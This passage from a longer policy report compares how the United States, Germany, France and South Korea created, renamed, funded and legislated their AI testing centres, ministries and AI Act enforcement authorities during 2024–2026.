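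Between these disputes, Trump tried to set up a more regular process. On 2 June he signed an order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), that called for a voluntary framework for companies to disclose their models to the government. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* lists those who had to develop the framework by 1 August: the Treasury, the Defense Department, the National Security Agency, the government's cybersecurity agency, NIST and the president's science adviser.

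The centre was reportedly going to have a "crucial" role. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that the White House finished the framework in August but had still not released it in September, so it is hard to judge how large that role is. A company can follow an unpublished framework if officials show it a copy, but Congress and the public cannot check whether it has.

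### Money and staff

Congress appropriated up to $10 million for the centre for the 2026 budget year, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*. The Associated Press reports the same figure and says it is about an eighth of AISI's annual budget. Transformer puts the centre's funding at about $15 million and AISI's at almost six times as much.

The two estimates differ mainly because Transformer counts half of a $10 million loan towards 2026. The centre is receiving the loan over two years from the Technology Modernization Fund, which lends agencies money to improve their technology. The two comparisons imply similar budgets for AISI, of $80 million (eight times $10 million) and $90 million (six times $15 million).

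The lower figure is the better guide to what the centre can count on, since the loan lasts only two years and agencies normally have to repay such loans. Even the $10 million is not guaranteed, because "up to" sets a maximum but no minimum. That maximum is the same as in 2024, when the models were far less capable.

AISI also has more than three times as many staff as the centre. Transformer nonetheless says the centre has some of the strongest technical talent in Washington, including its head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, who previously led work at OpenAI on making models behave as their developers intend. A small, skilled team can do good work on a few models at a time, but each change of director gives its members another reason to leave.

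### What the "super intelligence" order created

On 29 September 2026 Trump signed the White House's executive order *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026). It created no agency and gave no existing agency new powers over companies. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) summarizes it as an order to replace the term "Artificial Intelligence".

The order covers the executive branch's letters, websites, reports, policy documents and other non-statutory documents (Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*). It exempts older rules, contracts and grants, and otherwise applies only as far as the law allows (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*). The pages Trump posted also carried the signatures of six technology executives, including Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk of xAI. Their signatures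 had no legal effect on the order, which instructs only federal agencies.

Trump cited "the Constitution and the laws of the United States" as his authority in the order's opening clause, without naming a particular statute. This usual formula was enough because presidents can tell the agencies they supervise which words to use. It would not have been enough to change the legal meaning of those words, so the order defines super intelligence as whatever the US Code already defines as artificial intelligence. The Code's definition is a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people set, which includes ordinary spam filters as well as the most advanced models.

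Only Congress can replace the definition. The lawyer Dickey notes in *AI by any other name?* that the order gave the president's science adviser 60 days, until 28 November, to propose legislative language. Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, predicted in early December that Congress would not adopt the term, except for a model close to superintelligence in the ordinary sense of surpassing human abilities.

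The centre took its third name that autumn. Because no statute fixed the old name, the administration could replace it completely. By contrast, Trump ordered the government in 2025 to call the Department of Defense the Department of War, but the old name remains in the statutes until Congress amends them.

Trump did create a new body a few days later, separately from the order. On 4 October he announced a Super Intelligence Force on social media. Its task, in his words, is "coordinating the effort of the Federal Government" so that America continues to lead the world in the technology, while protecting Americans' interests (ABC News, *President Donald Trump announces creation of 'Super Intelligence Force' AI task force*, 2026). The director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, leads it, and Ruberry's *Trump unveils AI task force* (2026) names the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission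 as the other head. The Force is to consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organizations, operators of critical infrastructure and AI companies (Fortune, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*, 2026).

The announcement gave the Force no power over companies, but the Force's two leaders have their own legal powers. The Federal Trade Commission can sue businesses, and since *Trump v. Slaughter* its commissioners depend on the president for their jobs. The Force might therefore influence AI companies more in practice than the centre does, even though it is newer and has no known testing staff.

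It is not yet clear what the Force has done. Giella credits it with new guidance on how companies should comply with the law on AI, but that guidance came from a Justice Department task force with almost the same name, which may be a different body. The Force's role also overlaps with that of the centre, whose many duties have in theory included coordinating federal agencies on AI risks.

### Reporting to the White House

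The Associated Press reported in its November article that officials at the centre had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The reporter relied on two former government officials who did not want to be named. The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre, so the account is plausible but unconfirmed.

The centre is still formally part of NIST. It has no legal independence from the commerce secretary or the president, although the Associated Press calls it "an independent division" of the Commerce Department. Because an informal arrangement transfers no legal power and needs no order, it is hard to challenge, and a congressional committee would have no document to examine.

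Supporters of the arrangement think that working closer to Trump could give the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. The dispute over Anthropic's models supports their view, because other people had the president's attention even though the centre had the relevant expertise. British experience lends some support too, because AISI's letter of November 2026 quickly changed what the prime minister said in public.

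Critics fear that the White House might alter or suppress findings to please the technology industry, even on cyberattacks and biological weapons. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a research and advocacy group, wants nonpartisan or bipartisan experts to do this kind of work. The administration has a particular reason to dislike critical test results, which could suggest that the companies' voluntary safety pact is failing. In September Trump asked the companies for "tremendous self-policing" under the pact, and the administration has not explained how it will check that they keep to it.

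The critics are right about the danger, but the centre already had little independence. Even while its officials reported through NIST, the White House removed Burns and the administration stopped the centre's reports. Moving the officials closer to those in power might at least ensure that someone in power reads their findings.

Whether a testing centre publishes its findings seems more important than whom it reports to. Burnham asked AISI to publish its letter so that MPs and the companies could dispute the evidence. If the American centre sends its results only to the White House, a president who ignores a warning will face no questions about it.

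### The attempts to give the centre a statute

Members of both parties have tried to write the centre into law since 2024. That April, four senators introduced the Future of AI Innovation Act, which would have given the original institute a statutory basis for testing models and developing voluntary standards. The Senate Commerce Committee approved it in July and the House Science Committee approved a similar bill in September, but neither became law before that Congress ended in January 2025. If one had passed, Lutnick would probably have needed Congress's approval to rename the institute in June 2025.

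The current attempt is the AI Security and Innovation Act, which Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, brought to the House Science Committee. The committee approved it unanimously in June 2026. The bill would rename the centre the Center for AI Security and Innovation, make its existing work a legal duty and authorize $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032. An authorization only permits spending, so Congress would still have to appropriate the money each year.

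Obernolte himself called $20 million "insufficient". He offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million, then withdrew it, saying nobody yet knew how much the centre needed. Transformer attributes the lower figure to a House rule that bars new bills from authorizing more than the Appropriations Committee's ceiling, which in this case was $20 million. Brian Babin, who chairs the House Science Committee, supported a higher amount but did not want to endanger the bill's later progress.

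The bill also limits how many "critical technical experts" the centre can hire. Obernolte proposed removing the limit but withdrew that amendment too. The limit could stop the centre from growing when it needs to, and it would not prevent staff cuts.

Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, have a more ambitious draft, the Great American AI Act. It would authorize $100 million for the centre and move it out of NIST but keep it in the Commerce Department. The centre would license and oversee private organizations that audit AI models. The most advanced developers would have to hire a licensed auditor, but would not have to follow the auditor's recommendations.

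That would be a modest enforcement power. A company could still release a model after an auditor found a dangerous flaw in it, but the audit would make it harder for the company to claim later that it had not known of the flaw.

The draft has stalled over a different provision, which would override many state laws on AI. Most Democrats considered it too broad, and Transformer reported that this had all but ended the draft's chances in the present Congress. Its sponsors have tried to pass other parts separately. This is sensible, because the committee's unanimous vote shows that the centre itself is not the obstacle, and keeping the two together gives opponents of the state-law provision a reason to block the centre's statute as well.

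Of the four bills, the Senate's Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act comes closest to creating a regulator. Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced it in September 2025. It would give the main role to another department by creating an evaluation program in the Department of Energy. Developers of the most advanced systems would have to take part before deploying them, and violations would carry penalties of at least $1 million a day.

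| Proposal | Power over companies | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| Future of AI Innovation Act | None; voluntary testing and standards | Senate committee approved it in July 2024; expired in January 2025 |
| AI Security and Innovation Act | None; existing work becomes a legal duty | House committee approved it in June 2026 |
| Great American AI Act | Leading developers must hire a licensed auditor | Draft, stalled over state laws |
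| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Compulsory evaluation before deployment, with fines | Introduced in the Senate in September 2025 |

Any bill introduced in the present Congress expires on 3 January 2027 unless it has become law by then. The next Congress can take up the same text, but its sponsors would have to reintroduce it and repeat the committee stage.

Transformer argues that a statute would help insulate the centre from political influence and make it harder for a hostile administration to dismantle. The second claim is more convincing, because a president could not lawfully abolish a statutory centre alone. The case for insulation is weaker, because the House bill would leave the centre inside a department that the president controls, and *Slaughter* may have weakened its officials' protection from dismissal. A statute would also do little to stop an informal reporting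 arrangement. It would better protect the centre's independence if it required the centre to publish its findings and guaranteed it enough staff to produce them.

Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI, a research organization, told Transformer that with the $20 million the centre could do roughly what it does now, "but maybe a little bit better".

The House bill calls for a study of whether the centre should move to another Commerce office or become a separate agency within the department, and whether it needs more powers. Some members of Congress have discussed moving it to another department, because the Commerce Department's main mission is economic growth, which can conflict with safety. Possible hosts include the Energy Department, which has a supercomputing agreement with AI companies and experience with national security, the State Department, which has expertise in diplomacy,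 and the Defense Department, which has expertise in military uses of AI.

Each of these departments has its own interests, so a move would replace one conflict of interest with another. The Defense Department, for example, worries about AI's dangers but also buys it. A move would also take up some of a small team's time, and some of its specialists might leave. Giving the centre the power to demand models and incident reports would probably improve oversight more than moving it to another department.

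None of the legislative proposals is moving as fast as the technology. Bullock thinks Congress may do nothing for a while and then rush to strengthen the centre after "some scary thing happens". Congress created the Department of Homeland Security in much the same way. Even with new money, though, the centre could not train experienced AI testers in a few weeks.

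## Germany and France: ministries by executive decision, regulators by law

A German chancellor can create a ministry by signing a decree, and in France the president and the prime minister can do so together. Both countries need an act of parliament to create an independent regulator. The European Union's AI Act already contained the rules and most of the enforcement powers, so Germany and France mainly had to decide which authorities would use them. Both missed the deadline of 2 August 2025. Germany's law took effect almost a year late, and France still had no law in early December 2026.

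### The chancellor's decree

Under Germany's constitution, the Basic Law, the chancellor chooses the ministers and the federal president formally appoints them. The Basic Law does not fix the number of ministries, but it mentions a few ministers that a chancellor must have, such as those for finance, defence and justice. Otherwise, the government's rules of procedure let the chancellor set the broad outline of each minister's responsibilities. The chancellor does this by organizational decree (*Organisationserlass*), which needs no vote in the cabinet or in parliament.

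When a German chancellor moves a subject to another ministry by decree, a 2002 act automatically transfers the statutory powers over that subject, much as happens in Australia. Germany's federal budget code lets the government move the posts and money as well.

Politically, the chancellor has much less freedom, because nearly every German government is a coalition. The parties agree on how many ministries there will be and who gets each one before the Bundestag, the elected chamber, chooses a chancellor. In 2025 the Christian Democrats (CDU), their Bavarian sister party and the Social Democrats settled on sixteen ministries, seven of them for the Social Democrats. Friedrich Merz of the CDU signed the decree alone, but he was carrying out that agreement. He could legally abolish a ministry held by the Social Democrats, but they could then bring down his government.

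Regulators are different because, under Article 83 of the Basic Law, the sixteen states carry out federal laws with their own officials unless the Basic Law provides otherwise. Article 87(3) is one exception. It lets the federation create its own national authority where it has the power to legislate, but only by federal statute. An authority with regional offices also needs the consent of the Bundesrat, the chamber of state governments, and a majority of all members of the Bundestag. An office that tests AI models would hardly need regional branches, so a federal government with an ordinary majority could create one even if the states objected.

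### An environment ministry in under six weeks

When the reactor at Chernobyl exploded on 26 April 1986, West Germany's interior ministry was responsible for reactor safety, while other ministries dealt with food and health. No federal law set binding limits for contaminated food after such an accident, and the states set their own. The federal government's radiation experts recommended a limit of 500 becquerels of radioactive iodine per litre of milk, while Hesse chose 20.

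Chancellor Helmut Kohl created a ministry for the environment, nature conservation and nuclear safety on 6 June 1986, 41 days after the Chernobyl accident. He assembled it from parts of the interior, agriculture and health ministries. He also had an electoral reason to hurry, because his party governed Lower Saxony, which was to vote nine days later.

The new ministry could not make Hesse change its milk limit. The federal government gained the power to set uniform limits only when parliament passed an act in December 1986. The Federal Office for Radiation Protection, a specialist authority, took longer because it needed a statute under Article 87(3). It opened in November 1989, three and a half years after the accident.

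After a serious AI accident, Germany could therefore have a responsible minister within weeks, but new powers would probably take months and a new expert authority might take years. Although Kohl created the ministry in haste, it has existed for forty years, and chancellors have moved subjects in and out of it. Merz's decree, for example, returned climate protection to it from the economy ministry.

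### The digital ministry of 2025

Merz signed his decree on 6 May 2025, the day the Bundestag elected him, and it took effect immediately. The *Organisationserlass des Bundeskanzlers* (2025), published in the federal law gazette (Bundesgesetzblatt), creates a Federal Ministry for Digital Affairs and State Modernization in one sentence. The new ministry took over responsibilities from five other ministries and the Chancellery, the chancellor's own office.

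| From | Main responsibilities that moved |
|---|---|
| Chancellery | General digital policy, strategic foresight |
| Interior ministry | Digital public services, federal IT and networks, cybersecurity of the federal administration |
| Transport ministry | Digital and data policy, digital infrastructure |
| Economy ministry | Digital economy, data law, reducing bureaucracy |
| Finance ministry | Most of the federal IT centre, the government cloud |
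| Justice ministry | Leading the implementation of the AI Act |

The decree also addressed the usual disputes over staff and money. Each post moved with full funding, at rates set by the finance ministry and based on staffing on 1 January 2025. Specialists need personnel officers and accountants, so the new ministry also received support posts equal to 10% of the specialists it took over. For other transfers the maximum was 5%. Ministers had until 1 August to settle the remaining details. These rules are a sensible response to the funding shortages the OECD found in ministries reorganized partway through a budget year.

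Even so, the ministry needed months to organize itself. Its draft organization chart of 19 June (BMDS, 2025) names the minister and his deputies but leaves the heads of units blank. By August many of the names had been filled in, though a later chart (BMDS, 2025) still marks some posts as vacant. Other ministries were no quicker. According to an internal order (BMBFSFJ, 2025), the enlarged education and family ministry adapted its structure to the decree only on 1 November, almost six months after Merz signed it.

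One provision gives the digital ministry real power over the rest of government by requiring other ministries to get its consent for all significant IT spending, with exceptions for defence, the security services and tax administration.

The decree came at a bad time for AI oversight, because it moved responsibility for the AI Act to a ministry that had no staff of its own yet, less than three months before the deadline for naming national authorities.

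### How Germany chose its AI authorities

The authorities that Germany had to designate supervise AI products and their uses, such as software that screens job applicants. Companies that build general-purpose models answer mainly to the AI Office in Brussels. The German law therefore matters less for advanced models than for how businesses and public bodies use them.

Politics accounts for a good part of the delay. The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. Three months later Olaf Scholz's coalition collapsed, and Germany had no majority government until Merz took office the following May. That used up half of the year available. But Merz's cabinet then took nine months to adopt a bill, on 11 February 2026, according to the industry association Bitkom's *AI Act kommt nach Deutschland* (2026). The new ministry was still filling posts for part of that time, and it had to fit the law around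 dozens of existing federal and state authorities.

Parliament was faster. The government declared the bill particularly urgent, which let it send the text to the Bundestag on 9 March without waiting for the Bundesrat's opinion, which came on 27 March (Bundestag, *Stellungnahme des Bundesrates und Gegenäußerung der Bundesregierung*, 2026). The Bundestag voted on the bill on 11 June, and an attempt in the Bundesrat to send it to a mediation committee failed in July (Pappelbaum, *KI-Aufsicht in Deutschland*, 2026). The president signed the law on 22 July and it took effect on 29 July, five and a half months after the cabinet had adopted the bill. By then the AI Act had been in force for nearly two years, so the need for a statute explains less than a quarter of that time.

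Pappelbaum writes that the Bundesrat consented to the law. The law probably did not need this consent, because the enacting formula in the Bundesgesetzblatt's *Gesetz zur Durchführung der Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz* (2026) mentions only the Bundestag's decision. The Bundesrat can object to laws that do not need its consent, but the Bundestag can override the objection.

The law makes the Federal Network Agency, which already regulates telecommunications, energy, post and railways, the default authority for AI. The government had considered a single authority for all AI systems, possibly based on a treaty with the states. It rejected the idea mainly because it had too little time before the deadline, according to the Bundestag's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Durchführung der Verordnung (EU) 2024/1689* (2026). That reason is odd, since the bill reached the Bundestag seven months after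 the deadline, but a treaty would have needed the agreement of sixteen states and might have taken years.

Several other bodies share the work:

- The financial regulator supervises AI that banks and insurers use in their regulated business.
- Authorities that already check products such as machinery and medical devices also check the AI in them.
- State authorities supervise AI used by the states' own public bodies, and by the media for journalism or advertising.

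The government estimated the yearly cost to public administration at €49 million, with €33 million of that falling on the states and municipalities. In response, the Bundestag's digital committee strengthened the Federal Network Agency's coordinating role and added a joint committee of federal and state authorities, according to a Bundestag summary of the changes. The final text allows the agency to set up the joint committee but does not require it. In Bitkom's *Deutsche Umsetzung des AI Acts kommt* (2026), Susanne Dehmel said that a central agency working with other authorities made sense given Germany's complex administration.

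### The independent chamber and its limits

EU law requires fully independent bodies to supervise AI in the most sensitive areas, including policing, border control, the courts and elections. A country can give this work to its data protection authority or to another equally independent body. Germany set up a chamber inside the Federal Network Agency, made up of the agency's president and two vice-presidents. The chamber takes instructions from nobody, has sole authority over the agency's staff while they work for it, and must report to the Bundestag every year.

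The government gave several reasons for not choosing the data protection commissioner. Companies might not know which authority to approach, and two authorities might interpret the same rules differently. The two would also compete for scarce AI specialists, which is a convincing objection. The government also argued that data protection authorities concentrate on fundamental rights and lack experience with product rules. This argument is weaker when the police or the courts use AI, because rights are then the main concern.

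The chamber's independence also depends on its three officials, who have a second role running an agency whose other AI work the digital ministry supervises. There is no evidence that the ministry has abused this, but a separate authority would have kept the two roles apart.

The law treats public bodies more leniently than companies. Authorities cannot fine public bodies. If the agency suspects that a federal tax authority is breaking the rules, it needs the finance ministry's agreement to act. If the two don't agree by a deadline the agency sets, the case passes to the finance ministry, so the ministry can take over a case by withholding its agreement.

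The authorities have stronger powers over companies. They can demand documents, enter business premises and examine a system remotely through its programming interface. The AI Act allows fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover for prohibited uses of AI. A chancellor's decree could not have given the agency any of these powers.

How well the agency can use these powers depends on its staff. The government planned 43 posts, about ten of them for administration and support, which is few for a country of Germany's size. Slow work is risky because a company that submits a plan to test a high-risk system in real conditions outside a supervised programme automatically has permission if it hears nothing for 30 days. The law requires the government to evaluate the arrangement within 18 months, by the end of January 2028, and again within three years, and these evaluations will be a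 chance to request more staff.

### French ministries change with each government

In France the president appoints the prime minister and, on the prime minister's proposal, the other ministers. A decree then defines each minister's remit. Under rules from 1959, the decree must go to the Conseil d'État, the government's legal adviser, for an opinion and then to the Council of Ministers, chaired by the president, for discussion. Parliament does not vote on it. Ministers need new decrees whenever a new government rearranges their portfolios, which helps explain why France redesigned its ministries more often than any other country that Sieberer and colleagues studied.

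These changes can be less disruptive than they sound. A remit decree lists the directorates (the permanent divisions of the civil service) that a minister controls or may call on, so a directorate can keep its staff and offices when its minister changes.

France's AI portfolio shows how quickly ministerial responsibilities can change. President Emmanuel Macron dissolved the National Assembly in June 2024, and the election that followed left no camp with a majority. In September 2024 Clara Chappaz became the junior minister for AI under the research minister. Three months later, in the next government, she worked under the economy minister. On 5 October 2025 AI went to a minister who was also responsible for the civil service, but that government resigned the next day. A week later the portfolio was back under the economy minister. Ministers probably couldn't build up expertise in so short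 a time, though the directorates could.

An independent administrative authority has much more protection than a ministry. Since 2017, an organic law, which ranks above ordinary statutes, has said that only a statute can create such an authority and define its tasks. Its members serve fixed terms, and the government cannot dismiss them over policy. Even merging two authorities takes a statute. Arcom, which regulates broadcasting and online platforms, began work in January 2022 after parliament voted to combine two older bodies.

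### INESIA, an institute made of existing bodies

France set up its AI evaluation institute, INESIA, without involving parliament. Chappaz announced it on 31 January 2025, ten days before France hosted an international AI summit. Its four members are the national testing laboratory LNE, the cybersecurity agency ANSSI, the computing research institute Inria, and PEReN, a government unit that analyses digital platforms (LNE, 2025). The prime minister's defence and security secretariat and the economy ministry's enterprise directorate lead the institute together.

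INESIA is a network with a work programme but no legal personality, so it cannot employ people, own computers or sign a contract with an AI company. One of its members or the state has to do these things for it. It also has no power to make a company submit a model.

The advantage was that existing staff could do the testing. LNE alone reports more than 1,500 evaluations of AI systems over 15 years, including language, image and robotics systems. But most of that experience predates today's most capable models, and testing a robot's vision is different from testing whether a model can plan a cyberattack. Britain's AISI began with a large budget of its own and recruited specialists to test for such capabilities, which is probably the better approach for a government that can afford it.

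Because INESIA is a network, a government could let it lapse without announcing anything, but the laboratory and the research institute in it would keep their staff. If a British prime minister closed AISI, however, its team might disperse.

### Seventeen French authorities without a law

On 9 September 2025 two directorates of France's economy ministry published a plan to divide enforcement of the AI Act among existing bodies (DGCCRF and DGE, 2025). The DGCCRF, which protects consumers and investigates fraud, would coordinate daily enforcement and be the contact point for the public and the EU. The DGE, the enterprise directorate, would handle strategy and represent France on the EU's AI board. Neither directorate is independent of the government.

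The plan involves seventeen authorities. *EU AI Act Implementation*, an overview of the plan, counts fifteen kinds of AI use under the data protection authority, CNIL, fourteen under the DGCCRF and seven under Arcom. CNIL's share includes several prohibited practices, such as building facial recognition databases from images collected indiscriminately and inferring workers' emotions. France thus gave its data protection authority much of the sensitive work that Germany deliberately did not give to its own.

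The French choice makes good use of regulators' existing experience. In 2022, for example, CNIL fined the American company Clearview AI €20 million under data protection law for collecting photographs of faces online. But seventeen bodies need AI expertise, and most will find it hard to recruit. Germany also spreads the work widely, but its central agency must help the others with difficult cases.

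The government could not carry out its plan by decree, because only a statute can give CNIL and Arcom new tasks. The prime minister, François Bayrou, had lost a confidence vote the day before the government published the plan. Bertuzzi (2025), in *France eyes decentralized EU AI Act enforcement in draft national law*, noted the delays and the turmoil but reported that parliament was expected to treat the draft law as technical and might adopt it quickly.

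That expectation proved wrong. France usually implements EU rules through large bills that cover many subjects. One such bill was before the Senate in February 2026, and a committee summary describes many of its provisions as technical, including those that name authorities for EU regulations (Sénat, 2026). The government used an accelerated procedure and the Senate adopted the text at first reading, but Parliament had not passed it by 3 December, according to actuEL DJ's *Un nouveau Dadue, au contenu riche et à l’avenir incertain*.

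By then the government had introduced another bill of the same kind, and this one covers the AI Act. Its 52 articles deal with subjects from foreign investment to environmental crime. Vie publique's official file, *Projet de loi portant diverses dispositions d’adaptation au droit de l’Union européenne*, dates the text 25 November 2026, almost sixteen months after the EU's deadline.

| | Germany | France |
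|---|---|---|
| Government bill covering the AI Act | 11 February 2026 | 25 November 2026 |
| Vote in the elected chamber | 11 June 2026 | None by early December 2026 |
| Start | 29 July 2026 | No date |
| Coordinating body | Federal Network Agency | DGCCRF, with the DGE for strategy |
| Most sensitive uses | Independent chamber in the agency | Largely CNIL |

France published its plan five months before the German cabinet adopted a bill, yet Germany finished first. The legal requirement was much the same in both countries, but Merz's coalition had a narrow majority in the Bundestag, while no French government since 2024 has had a majority in the National Assembly. France also put its AI Act provisions in a bill with dozens of unrelated articles, which probably slows them further because a dispute over any article can hold up the rest.

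The French parliament has little time to pass the new bill, because France elects a president in April 2027 and parliament usually stops sitting several weeks before a presidential election. Until a law passes, CNIL and the DGCCRF can act against AI companies under data protection and consumer law, but they cannot use the AI Act powers they would get under the plan.

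## South Korea and Brazil: presidents whose ministries are set in legislation

South Korea and Brazil both have presidential systems in which only a law can create or abolish a ministry, whereas some other presidents, such as Turkey's, can set up ministries by decree. Nearly every new South Korean president still rearranges the ministries, and Brazil's last two presidents did so on their first day in office. A South Korean president has to wait for the legislature to vote, while a Brazilian president can make the change first and ask for approval afterwards.

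### How South Korea rewrites its list of ministries

South Korea's constitution leaves the establishment and functions of each ministry to an act of the National Assembly, a single chamber with 300 seats. The Government Organization Act therefore lists the ministries and their functions. The president can rearrange the divisions inside a ministry by decree, but even changing an agency's rank can require a vote in the Assembly. According to the Ministry of Data and Statistics, revisions of the act in 1961, 1990, 2005 and 2025 raised it from a bureau to a ministry.

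South Korean presidents serve a single five-year term, and responsibility for science and technology policy has moved between ministries under most of them. Roh Moo-hyun had one ministry for science and another for information and communications. Lee Myung-bak merged science with education in 2008 and divided communications policy among several bodies. Park Geun-hye then wanted to combine science and communications in a Ministry of Science, ICT and Future Planning, which she expected to create new industries and jobs. Korea Information Society (2013), a blog on the country's digital policy, reproduces a government chart of all three arrangements.

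Park's party, Saenuri, submitted her reorganization bill on 30 January 2013, almost four weeks before she took office. The opposition could hold up the bill even though Saenuri had just over half of the seats, which would once have been enough to pass it. A 2012 reform had largely stopped the speaker from bringing a bill to a vote without the opposition's agreement, and ending a filibuster took three fifths of all members.

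The impasse over the reorganization bill concerned broadcasting. The Korea Communications Commission, which included members chosen by the opposition, licensed broadcasters. Park wanted to move much of this work to the new ministry, under a minister she chose. On 4 March her nominee for the post, the technology entrepreneur Kim Jeong-hoon, withdrew, saying that "my dreams were also shattered", according to a news agency report in Innovation and Economic Analysis' *Science Minister Nominee Resigns Amid Impasse Over Gov't Reorganization Bill* (2013).

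Korea Information Society's *Agreement reached on new super ministry* (2013) records that the parties reached a deal 47 days after Saenuri submitted the bill. They then disagreed about who the deal gave the final say on licences for terrestrial broadcasters. Saenuri thought it was the minister, and the opposition thought it was the commission. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Stalemate postpones Assembly vote* reports that the Assembly called off a vote and the government cancelled a cabinet meeting. The bill passed on 22 March, 25 days into Park's presidency.

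Even then the ministry had no leader. In April, members of an Assembly committee refused to endorse Park's second nominee, so she had to postpone receiving the ministry's five-year plan (Jun 2013, *Science, fisheries ministries still lack leadership*). The deadlock delayed her government by several weeks, but the opposition was defending a licensing body against a minister's control, which is a reasonable use of a veto.

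Presidents without a majority have had to settle for what the opposition would accept. Moon Jae-in, whose party held well under half of the seats, waited 71 days after taking office in 2017 for a revision to the law that renamed the science ministry and created a ministry for small businesses. *Assembly approves government reorganization* (Kim, 2017) reports that the Assembly passed it only after the parties had agreed on the terms. Yoon Suk Yeol promised in 2022 to abolish the gender equality ministry, but the opposition-controlled Assembly left it in place when it approved other parts of his plan in February 2023.

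### Eleven days in September 2025

Lee Jae-myung became president in June 2025 with much stronger support in the Assembly, where his Democratic Party had a clear majority and smaller allied parties brought the total to about three fifths of the seats. The party's floor leader proposed a revision of the Government Organization Act on 15 September, and the Assembly passed it on 26 September by 174 votes to 1, with 5 abstentions, according to Asia Economy's *Government Organization Act Amendment Passed in National Assembly Led by Ruling Party*. The main opposition party had begun a filibuster the day before, but the ruling party and its allies ended the debate after 24 hours, and the opposition party boycotted the vote. Only 180 members took part, which suggests that the ruling party and its allies had hardly any votes to spare.

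The revision raised the science minister to deputy prime minister, a rank no science minister had held since 2008. MLex's *South Korea's science ministry upgraded to lead government AI policy* (2025) reports that only one other ministry has this status and that the science ministry gained authority to direct other government bodies on AI policy. The revision also split the finance ministry in two, moved most energy policy to the environment ministry and abolished the Prosecutors' Office after a one-year transition. The first changes took effect on 1 October.

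A subcommittee reviewed the 339-page bill in 2 hours and 20 minutes, according to Asia Economy's *Law Passed After Only 2 Hours and 20 Minutes of Review*. Because South Korean laws name the ministry responsible for them, the bill had to amend other laws in more than 600 places. Staff spent the following weekend correcting the bill and found that it gave some ministers the wrong titles. Another committee then found that it amended an expired law on the 2018 Winter Olympics. Australia has a general rule on ministers' powers that makes such amendments to other laws unnecessary.

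The ruling party also replaced the Korea Communications Commission with a new media commission. This removed the chair, a Yoon appointee, before their term ended. In 2013 the party's forerunner had delayed a new government for weeks to protect the same commission's powers. A president with the support of three fifths of the Assembly can thus remove a regulator's leaders by abolishing the regulator, even if the law protects them from dismissal.

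The party did drop one large item, a plan to move financial policy from the financial regulator to the finance ministry, probably partly because an opposition member chaired the committee responsible for some of the related bills.

### Korea's AI committee and safety institute

South Korea set up its AI bodies without revising the Government Organization Act. Yoon created a presidential AI committee by decree in 2024, and President Lee replaced it with the National AI Strategy Committee by another decree on 4 September 2025. Shin & Kim's *‘AI 컨트롤타워’ 국가인공지능전략위원회 구성 본격화* (2025), a law firm's briefing, compares the two. The new committee has 50 members instead of 45 and three vice-chairs instead of one. Unlike the old committee, it also coordinates ministries' AI policies and checks whether ministries carry them out.

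The Assembly wrote the reorganized committee into the AI Basic Act three months later (Yoo, 2025, *South Korea AI Basic Act amendment approved*). Legislation followed the executive's decision, much as it does in Canada. The committee can set a direction for the whole government but has no authority over companies. On 6 November 2026, for example, it decided that ministries should amend the AI Basic Act and other existing laws before proposing new ones (김, 2026, *AI 입법, 기존 법률 개정 우선…국가AI전략위 3차 전체회의서 확정*). It made an exception for defence and security, which the act does not cover.

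South Korea's AI safety institute opened in November 2024 inside ETRI, a government-funded research institute for electronics and telecommunications. It started with eight staff and planned to grow to about 30. Its director, Kim Myung-joo, stressed that it was not a regulatory agency, according to Asia Economy's *Kim Myung-joo, Inaugural Director, "Active International Cooperation"*. The article also mentions concerns that, as part of ETRI, the institute had too few people for its international work. The AI Basic Act now devotes an article to the institute (official translation by KLRI, 2026), giving it a basis in law that AISI and CAISSI lack.

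### The AI Basic Act

The Assembly passed the AI Basic Act on 26 December 2024. The act combined 19 bills and had support from both main parties, according to Asia Economy's *"Not the End but the Beginning" AI Basic Act Passed*. The parties agreed on little else at the time. Yoon had tried to impose martial law three weeks earlier, and the Assembly had since impeached him, which suspended him from office. The act is largely industrial policy, which probably helped it pass. Lawmakers estimate that 80 to 90% of it promotes the industry, according to Seungmin Helen Lee's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026).

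The act took effect on 22 January 2026 and gives its main powers to the science minister. Shin & Kim's *AI Basic Act Update* (2026) and Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026) describe them:

- Developers must report to the minister how they assess and manage the risks of their most advanced models. This applies to models that took at least 10^26 calculations to train and could widely affect people's fundamental rights.
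- Companies can ask the minister whether a product counts as "high-impact", a category that includes AI for hiring and lending and carries extra safety duties.
- The minister can investigate companies, order them to correct violations and suspend a service that threatens safety.
- Fines go up to 30 million won, or about $21,000.

On paper, this gives the South Korean minister more authority over AI developers than AISI or CAISI has. A subcommittee added the minister's power to investigate late in the process, at a single meeting in November 2024, according to Asia Economy. But developers submit the results of their own assessments and do not have to hand over the model for testing. The maximum fine of 30 million won is trivial for a large company. A suspension order could cost a company much more in lost sales, but the penalty for ignoring one is the same fine.

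The ministry has barely used these powers. It promised to impose no fines for at least a year and, during that time, to investigate only exceptional cases, such as those involving deaths or human rights violations. Many companies were still confused in September 2026. *AI기본법 곳곳 '해석 공백'…워터마크·고영향AI 혼선 여전* (조, 2026) reports that the act's help desk had received 461 online inquiries, 212 of them about the duty to tell users about AI and to label what it generates.

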